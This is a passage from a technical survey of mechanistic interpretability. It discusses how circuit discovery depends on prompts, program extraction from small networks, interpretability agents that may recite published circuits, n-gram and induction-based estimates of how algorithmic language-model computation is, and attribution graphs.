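The circuit found for a task depends on the prompts used to find it. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the type of item. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three models, testing each version's circuit on the other version. Both circuits carried over in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports that different prompt templates trigger different circuits. It concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable,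 because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

A circuit search can also hide differences between mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed sums with questions about which object is in which box, the search returned a single circuit for Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the box questions, although the circuit found for each task alone scored 0.12 or less on the other task. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a task, as people define it, corresponds to one mechanism in the model.

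Rai and colleagues tried to derive the groups from the model itself, by clustering prompts according to which connections mattered for each. In the seven pairs where neither version's circuit carried over to the other, between 87 and 100 per cent of prompts fell into clusters dominated by one version, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In the other pairs, the clusters' circuits did not consistently differ more than those of random groups. The researchers still wrote all the prompts and, in these tests, chose the number of clusters in advance.

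*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) needs less human input. Its method starts from ordinary text, groups similar predictions automatically and finds a circuit for each of thousands of groups. It sets features to zero and measures the effect on the probability of the actual next token, so nobody has to write matched prompts. But some groups that seemed to have a single mechanism turned out to combine several.

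### Turning trained networks into program code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process from training a network to writing out its algorithm. They used small recurrent networks, which keep a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes what they have read so far. The method has four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes and look for the smallest one that is right on every test example.
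2. Simplify its weights, by changing coordinates and rounding weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for short formulas that reproduce how the labels change, and write them as a Python program.

In step 3, for example, states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

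A network trained to add binary numbers had four clusters of hidden states, which two bits can label. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the program computes both new bits from the old b:

new a = 1 if an odd number of b, c and d are 1, otherwise 0

new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

Here a is the digit of the answer and b is the carry. To add 3 and 1, the program reads 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, with the lowest digit first, and outputs 0, 0, 1, which is 4. The method recovered carrying without examples of human code.

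The method produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only example inputs and outputs, solved 30 but failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved. The method failed when noise put wrong entries in the table of states, or when a network stored information as a continuous quantity, as one did when finding the most common number in a list. It extracted a running sum modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. The networks could do all these tasks, because Michaud and colleagues had discarded any task that the networks could not learn perfectly.

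This success may not carry over to language models, for several reasons. The method works only if hidden states fall into a manageable number of clusters, but a residual stream holds many features in superposition, in combinations that may seldom recur. The method labels clusters with bits by trying every possible assignment, and there are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. Each small network also had one task with an exact answer, so the researchers could require a program that was always right. A language model does many tasks with the same weights, and ordinary text often has several reasonable next tokens. Even the choice of bits and whole numbers as the variables was a human assumption. Michaud and colleagues leave transformers and much larger networks to future work.

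### Programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used a less exact method that works on language models. They showed a language model examples of where a head attends in simple stories and asked it for a Python program that predicts this from the text. They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention weights:

overlap = (sum of the smaller weight at each pair of positions) / (sum of the larger weight at each pair)

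For each head, they kept the program with the highest overlap, even if the language model had written it for a different head. The average overlap was 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama and 79 per cent for Llama-3B, although the paper's appendix gives 61 per cent for GPT-2 and 67 per cent for TinyLlama.

These programs describe where a head attends but not what it writes. Replacing the attention of a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16 per cent. But many of the programs just attend to the first token. In TinyLlama, deleting the heads whose programs fit best did no more harm than replacing their attention, until about a quarter of all heads had been deleted. Replacing those heads without much harm is therefore little evidence that the programs are right.

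The programs also use human concepts. They can call software that analyses grammar, and programs based on syntax were more common in GPT-2's middle layers. A machine can run these programs without understanding grammar because people have already built grammatical categories into the software.

### Discovery or recitation

If a language model writes the explanation, it may also be repeating something from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits. The agent received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and could inspect attention patterns, use the logit lens and run activation patching. GPT-5 then compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones. The agent used its tools about 14 times per component, yet it did about as well as a version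 that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it any experiments. It listed all three main name movers, all four S-inhibition heads, both previous-token heads and all four induction heads by layer and number. It also called two heads duplicate-token heads, though the published circuit does not classify them that way. During the analysis itself, the agent never mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the paper. Agreement with a published circuit is therefore weak evidence of discovery, even when the wording looks original.

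To test whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed each experimental result with a shuffled copy of itself. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled copy made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, then fell sharply. If the agent had relied on memory alone, its accuracy would have stayed high. But it could have used the experiments to choose among roles it remembered, so the drop doesn't show that it would have found those roles by itself.

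The published descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160m a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately would score lower for doing so.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reduced the risk of recitation by leaving out the name task and using 84 small transformers built from known programs. Its agents were also given the circuit, so they did not have to find it. They assigned each part of the circuit one of five abstract roles, such as "router" or "aggregator", and described what it did. The best agent got 79 per cent of the roles right, though calling every part a "mapper" would have scored 44 per cent. The best average score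 for descriptions was 0.59 out of 1. Leaving out the experiments that test each hypothesis lowered this score by only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the model, so most of the score came from the agents' first guesses.

Performance on these artificial circuits poorly predicted performance on a natural one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best description score on the artificial circuits, but on a ten-part circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, human raters judged only one of its descriptions fully correct, compared with eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gemini often mistook signals that merely accompany the answer for causes of it.

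### Structure without labels

The case for relying on structure is that the same operations work on very different content. The binding tags from a task about shapes also work for capitals, and researchers can use algorithmic core extraction to compare models without naming what their subspaces represent. In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) propose building a library of such operations, including duplicate detection and copy suppression, and studying how models combine them. They would start from known algorithms, such as graph search, and test whether a model uses them. This requires knowledge of algorithms rather than language, but it may miss an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

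Structure can also show which parts have similar functions. Haklay and colleagues swapped the QK circuits of two heads, then their OV circuits, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Swapping heads with the same function should change little. The researchers then scored groupings of heads from −1 to 1, where a high score means that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. For the name circuit in GPT-2 small, the published grouping scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28 and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03. The published classes therefore reflect a real but not sharp difference between heads, although the measure doesn't show what any group does.

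The main objection to relying on structure alone is that a person can't tell what a model is doing from a wiring diagram without labels. For example, someone who had only a network trained on modular addition could discover that it adds, but could not tell which token stands for 1. Doubling every number modulo 5 turns 3 + 4 = 2 into 1 + 3 = 4, which is also true, and every other sum stays true as well. An addition table without labels therefore fits more than one numbering. Modulo 113, it fits 112 of them.

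The missing labels don't affect predictions of the network's output, because every numbering leads to the same output token. They matter more when a person wants to know what a language model's computation is about. An induction head copies a character's name and a password in the same way, but people can tell which one it is copying by reading the tokens. Variables in the middle of a model often have no corresponding token to read. Rai and colleagues note that someone still has to work out what each of their clusters represents, and they leave open what to do with clusters that people struggle to describe.

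Judging whether a computation is correct also requires human concepts. Michaud and colleagues proved that the program they extracted from a network adds any two binary numbers, not just those in the test set. The proof required a definition of addition, which the researchers had to supply themselves.

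## How much of a language model's computation is algorithmic

No published study seems to have directly measured what share of a language model's computation follows short, general rules like those in the known circuits. Several partial measures exist, but they are percentages of different things, such as predicted tokens, attention heads, prompts or weights, so one can't add or average them. Most come from models far smaller than today's commercial ones.

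### Matching predictions with counts from the training text

The highest figures come from n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next token from how often each token followed the preceding n − 1 tokens in its training text. The bigram table of a model with no attention layers is the case n = 2.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared transformers with a larger family of such rules. Each rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps some, ignores others and replaces others with a wildcard. It then looks up the resulting pattern in the training text:

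p(token) = (times the token followed the pattern) / (times the pattern occurred)

In one children's story, "Roxy loved to" continues with "climb", but the transformer predicted "play". The rule that matches a full stop, any single token, and then "loved to" also predicted "play".

Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model ranked the same token first.

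| Rules available | Number of rules | Agreement, TinyStories | Agreement, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the longest recent sequence that occurs in the training text | 1 | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best rule that keeps an unbroken run of recent tokens | 8 | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Best rule that may also ignore tokens | 128 | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Best rule that may also use wildcards | 378 | 78.0% | 65.0% |

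With another measure of closeness, the figures in the last row rise to 79 and 68 per cent.

The last three rows overstate how well n-grams predict the model, because Nguyen chose the rule after seeing the model's answer. If five rules each agreed with a model 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another, at least one would agree in 83 per cent of cases (1 − 0.7⁵), even though none predicts the model well on its own. The effect is smaller for Nguyen's rules because they overlap heavily. Nguyen also mentions the extreme case of one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each always predicting its own token. Choosing the best rule afterwards would then give perfect agreement without explaining anything about how the model makes its predictions.

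Nguyen also measured the distance between the rule's prediction and the model's, defined as how much probability would have to move between tokens to make them match. If the model gives "play" 0.6 and "climb" 0.4 while the rule gives them 0.9 and 0.1, both rank "play" first, but the distance is 0.3. The average distance for the best of the 378 rules was 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.47 and 0.60 for the single fixed rule. The larger set therefore describes the model better, though even its best rules often get the probabilities wrong.

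The fixed rule is the fairer test, and it matched the Wikipedia model less than half the time. Nguyen calls the closer matches descriptions rather than explanations, because the account gives no way to tell in advance which rule will fit. If a transformer does something like choosing among hundreds of rules, much of its computation may go into choosing one.

N-gram rules describe some of a model's predictions better than others. Nguyen trained five models on the same stories in different orders and found that where the models agreed closely, some n-gram rule usually fitted their predictions well, even for sequences that were rare in training. But the rules use only counts from the training text, so they leave out everything a model learns from the prompt, including induction. Nguyen also considers it clear that the best current models go well beyond n-grams, for example when they write a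 thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

### What changes with model size

Larger models depend less on short n-grams. On Wikipedia, the best rule that used at most one token of context matched the predictions of Nguyen's 160-million-parameter model 25.9 per cent of the time and those of the 1.4-billion-parameter model 24.3 per cent of the time. With seven tokens of context, the match was slightly higher for the larger model, at 65.0 per cent compared with 63.8.

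Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found a similar shift in models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They predicted the log-probability a model gives to a word from a weighted sum of three quantities: the word's frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. The sum explained up to 98 per cent of the variance early in training, when the models mostly followed word frequency. It explained less later, especially in the largest Pythia models, but never less than 50 per cent. In larger models, word frequency had less weight and the probability given the previous four words had more.

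Frequent words and words that fit the topic are more likely to come next, so any accurate predictor's output will correlate with word frequency and topic fit, however the predictor works inside. These two quantities can therefore explain half the variance without explaining half the computation.

In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) tested language models on 3,085 short sentence beginnings that people had also completed, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The rank correlation between the model's scores for candidate words and 5-gram scores from Wikipedia was 0.57 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. As model size increased over this range, the models' rankings came closer to people's answers.

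This seems to conflict with the greater weight that Michaelov and colleagues found for five-word sequences in larger models. But 5-gram scores fall back on shorter sequences when the full one is missing from the reference text, which probably happens often with sentences that psychologists made up. Jacobs and Grobol may therefore have measured mainly a declining reliance on short sequences. Neither result shows what replaces the n-grams. It could be another simple procedure, such as induction over a long context, or something that no one has described.

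### Predictors built from matching and copying

If language models rely heavily on induction, a predictor that does little else should perform well. *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor that searches the preceding text for sequences like the current one. It combines exact n-gram matches with approximate matches, using a neural network to measure similarity. The predictor improved next-token prediction by up to 25 percentage points over earlier interpretable predictors and considerably narrowed the gap to large language models.

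The gain shows how much repetition in text a copying procedure can exploit. It has two weaknesses as an estimate of what transformers do. The gap did not close, and the approximate matches depend on a neural network whose outputs also need explaining, so only the exact part of the predictor can be fully described without using concepts.

A model may also fail to use a procedure that would improve its predictions. *In-context n-gram heads*, which generalize induction heads to matches of several tokens, are easy to build into an architecture by hand. According to *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), adding them to a transformer lowered its perplexity on ordinary text by 6.7 per cent, a drop in loss of about 0.07 nats. If the transformer had already learned to do all of this matching itself, the extra heads should have made little difference. So, at least in models of about 340 million parameters,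 the transformer copies less than would help it predict text.

### A limit on literal induction

Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7 per cent of tokens in the HAPAX training data completed a pair that had already occurred in the same text. The simplest form of induction could therefore predict at most that share of the tokens in those data.

If the correct next token has never followed the current one in a text, literal induction can't produce it. So

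share of tokens that literal induction predicts correctly ≤ 31.7%

The actual share must be lower, because a token may have been followed by different tokens earlier in the text. In "the king saw the queen and the king bowed", only the second "king" completes a pair that appeared earlier, "the king". A head that copied what followed the most recent "the" would wrongly predict "queen". A head that spread its attention evenly over what followed both earlier uses of "the" would support "king" and "queen" equally.

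Many of the tokens that literal induction could predict are also predictable without it. A long text soon repeats "of the", and each repeat counts towards the 31.7 per cent, although a bigram table would also give "the" a high probability after "of". An induction head improves prediction most for pairs that are common in one text and rare elsewhere, such as the parts of an unusual name.

Counting pairs of similar tokens as well raises the limit to 52.5 per cent, but this probably includes matches that would not help a copying head, because the threshold was so low (a cosine similarity of 0.3 between embeddings). The soft matching that D'Angelo and colleagues describe can raise the limit further. The limit is also higher for longer passages, where each pair has more chances to recur, and for code, which is more repetitive than most prose.

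HAPAX training gives a rough idea of how much these tokens matter for prediction. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model's validation loss was 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for an ordinary model and 2.70 for a model trained with the same number of random tokens left out of the loss. The gap overstates the contribution of induction because HAPAX also penalizes copying.

The 31.7 per cent figure limits the share of tokens that induction heads can predict correctly, not the share of computation they perform. An induction head runs at every position, including those where it finds no match or copies the wrong token. The figure also doesn't limit other simple procedures, because addition, successor heads and copying by place in a pattern can all produce a token that has never followed the current one.

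### Counting heads

Another approach is to count the attention heads that have a known role. The count depends heavily on the threshold for assigning a role. In the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model of Şahin and colleagues, 12 of the 128 heads, or about 9 per cent, had a prefix-matching score above 0.8. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.3 and finds 13 to 15 induction heads in models with 1.7 billion parameters. The proportion can be larger in very small models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists two previous-token heads, one current-token head and two induction heads in a two-layer model.

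The number of induction heads is also a poor guide to how much a model copies, because fewer parts can do the same amount of copying. "Copy-Paste Language Models" describes a design with a separate component for copying. Outside that component, a model with this design had only four induction heads at the same threshold, but the whole model copied random sequences better than ordinary models did.

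A head's label also doesn't show how many jobs the head does. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens, which contain no names, and measured what each head added to the logit of the correct next token. Most of the name movers and backup name movers raised it, and the negative name movers lowered it, so these heads evidently do more than choose between names. If we label heads by every task they contribute to, the shares of heads with each label can add up to far more than 100 per cent. And since removing one task's heads often harms other tasks about as much, a head's presence in a circuit is weak evidence of what it mainly does.

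Even a correct label does not account for everything a head does. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that Redwood had replaced an induction head's attention scores in two-layer models with a simple rule: attend to the first token and to exact one-token matches. This recovered about 65 per cent of the loss caused by removing the head, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10 per cent. These figures are higher than the 35 per cent that the simple account recovered in Redwood's causal scrubbing experiments, but this test replaced only the head's attention scores.

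Most of a transformer's parameters are in its MLP layers, so even a complete catalogue of attention heads would leave most of the model undescribed.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

Attribution graphs include the MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced these layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates their outputs using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. Only about a hundred of these features are active at each token, out of as many as 10 million in an 18-layer model.

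The 18-layer model predicted the same next token on 50 per cent of test prompts after Ameisen and colleagues replaced its MLP layers with their largest transcoder. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. This excluded the easiest tokens and all the model's errors, so the figure could be higher or lower on ordinary text.

To study a single prompt, researchers add corrections that make the replacement model's output exactly match the original's, so this match is no evidence that the graph is right. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. The graph doesn't show what causes these nodes, so any influence they have on the answer is unexplained. The graphs are also very large. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, with a 20 per cent reduction in the share of behaviour explained, but a pruned graph can still have hundreds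 of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention patterns fixed, so a graph can trace what a head moved between positions, but not why the head attended there. In their example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, probably because it acts mainly on the attention patterns.

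An induction head differs from other copying heads in the match its QK circuit performs, and these graphs leave that match out. A model's output on a prompt could depend entirely on induction, and the graph might still show only a token arriving from an earlier position.

Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by suppressing groups of features in the original model, and the effects mostly agree with the graphs. But even a graph that passes these checks measures how much of a prediction people can interpret, not how much of it is algorithmic. A graph may be easy to read because it consists of a few stored associations with clear labels.

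### Counting weights

One could examine the weights directly instead of choosing prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compute a virtual weight between two transcoder features, which is the same for every prompt and measures how strongly one feature would act on the other through the residual stream.

Many of these virtual weights have no effect in practice. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly all of them have some connection, and two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if no text ever activates both. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. Many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no obvious relation to games.

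Their remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source feature is when the target feature is active:

adjusted weight = V × E[a_source × a_target] / E[a_target]

Here a is a feature's activation and E is the average over many texts. If activations are either 0 or 1, a weight of 4 between features that are never active together becomes 0, and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 when the source is active in 80 per cent of the cases where the target is. After this adjustment, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

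The adjustment can rank extremely small weights among the most important, so the ranking may reflect which features occur together more than how they are connected. It also handles inhibition badly, because when one feature suppresses another, the two are rarely active together.

A percentage of weights would therefore mean little by itself, because it depends on whether interference counts as computation. If it does, much of the total consists of connections that never affect an output. Excluding interference makes the total depend on the texts used to identify the connections that matter. The critic of the skip-trigram tables raised the same problem for one-layer models.

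### Why a matching prediction is weak evidence

Different procedures often predict the same token, in which case a correct prediction doesn't show which one the model used. This is a problem for all the figures based on tokens. In an article about Barack Obama, for example, the token after "Barack" is nearly always "Obama". A bigram table predicts this from the training text, an induction head predicts it from earlier in the article, and a model could also predict it from stored facts about American presidents.

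Distinguishing a bigram table from an induction head requires text on which their predictions differ. If a story introduces a character called Barack Smith, then the next time "Barack" appears, the bigram table still favours "Obama", while an induction head favours "Smith". The prefix-matching test uses random tokens for the same reason. Ordinary text contains few such cases, so very different mechanisms can make the same predictions on most of it.

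A model sometimes has several procedures for producing the same output. Feucht and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7b, either the token heads or the concept heads are enough to copy English words. The copied words alone therefore don't show which heads produced them.

Disagreement can also mislead, because a model can run a procedure even when its final prediction shows no sign of it. An induction head may raise the probability of a token that other parts of the model then suppress. The small model that learned to follow chains of variables kept its old shortcut even where later heads overrode it. Ablation and patching therefore provide better evidence than agreement does, though they cover far fewer cases.

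### Look-up tables and stored facts

Any estimate must also decide whether a look-up counts as an algorithm. Some of the steps in language-model addition are look-ups. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder is active when the sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. If f(x, y) is that sum, measured from the threshold, for the numbers x and y, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because each number contributes the same amount to both sides. A feature that responded to every pair adding up to 5 would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive as well, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong. No such feature can recognize a sum in one step.

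Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has intermediate features, which they call look-up table features, for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. When they suppressed the features for 6 and 9 in 36 + 59, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. Each feature covers a narrow case, which is partly why it is hard to say whether models add by heuristics or by a general algorithm. But a table of only 100 combinations of last digits gives the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

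Facts don't compress in this way. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65 per cent. One of the two main paths in the graph leads from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and the other leads from the name to features about basketball. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features at the start of either path, the probability of "basketball" changed greatly, but the other path changed much less.

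One can describe the look-up of Michael Jordan's sport without human concepts. If tokens 512 and 88 occur in sequence and the text ends with a certain phrase, the model raises the logit of token 7,790. But this rule covers only Jordan, and no operation on the token numbers would give the right sport for another athlete. Describing a thousand such facts this way takes about a thousand rules, whereas a single formula covers every sum in modular addition.

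As with the name movers, a much shorter description is that the model gives each athlete's sport, but using it requires knowing who the athletes are and what they play. N-grams have the same problem. "Count what followed this pattern" is a short rule, but for each sequence length, the table it needs can have almost as many rows as the training text has tokens, and some rows have high counts because of grammar, common knowledge and what people choose to write about.
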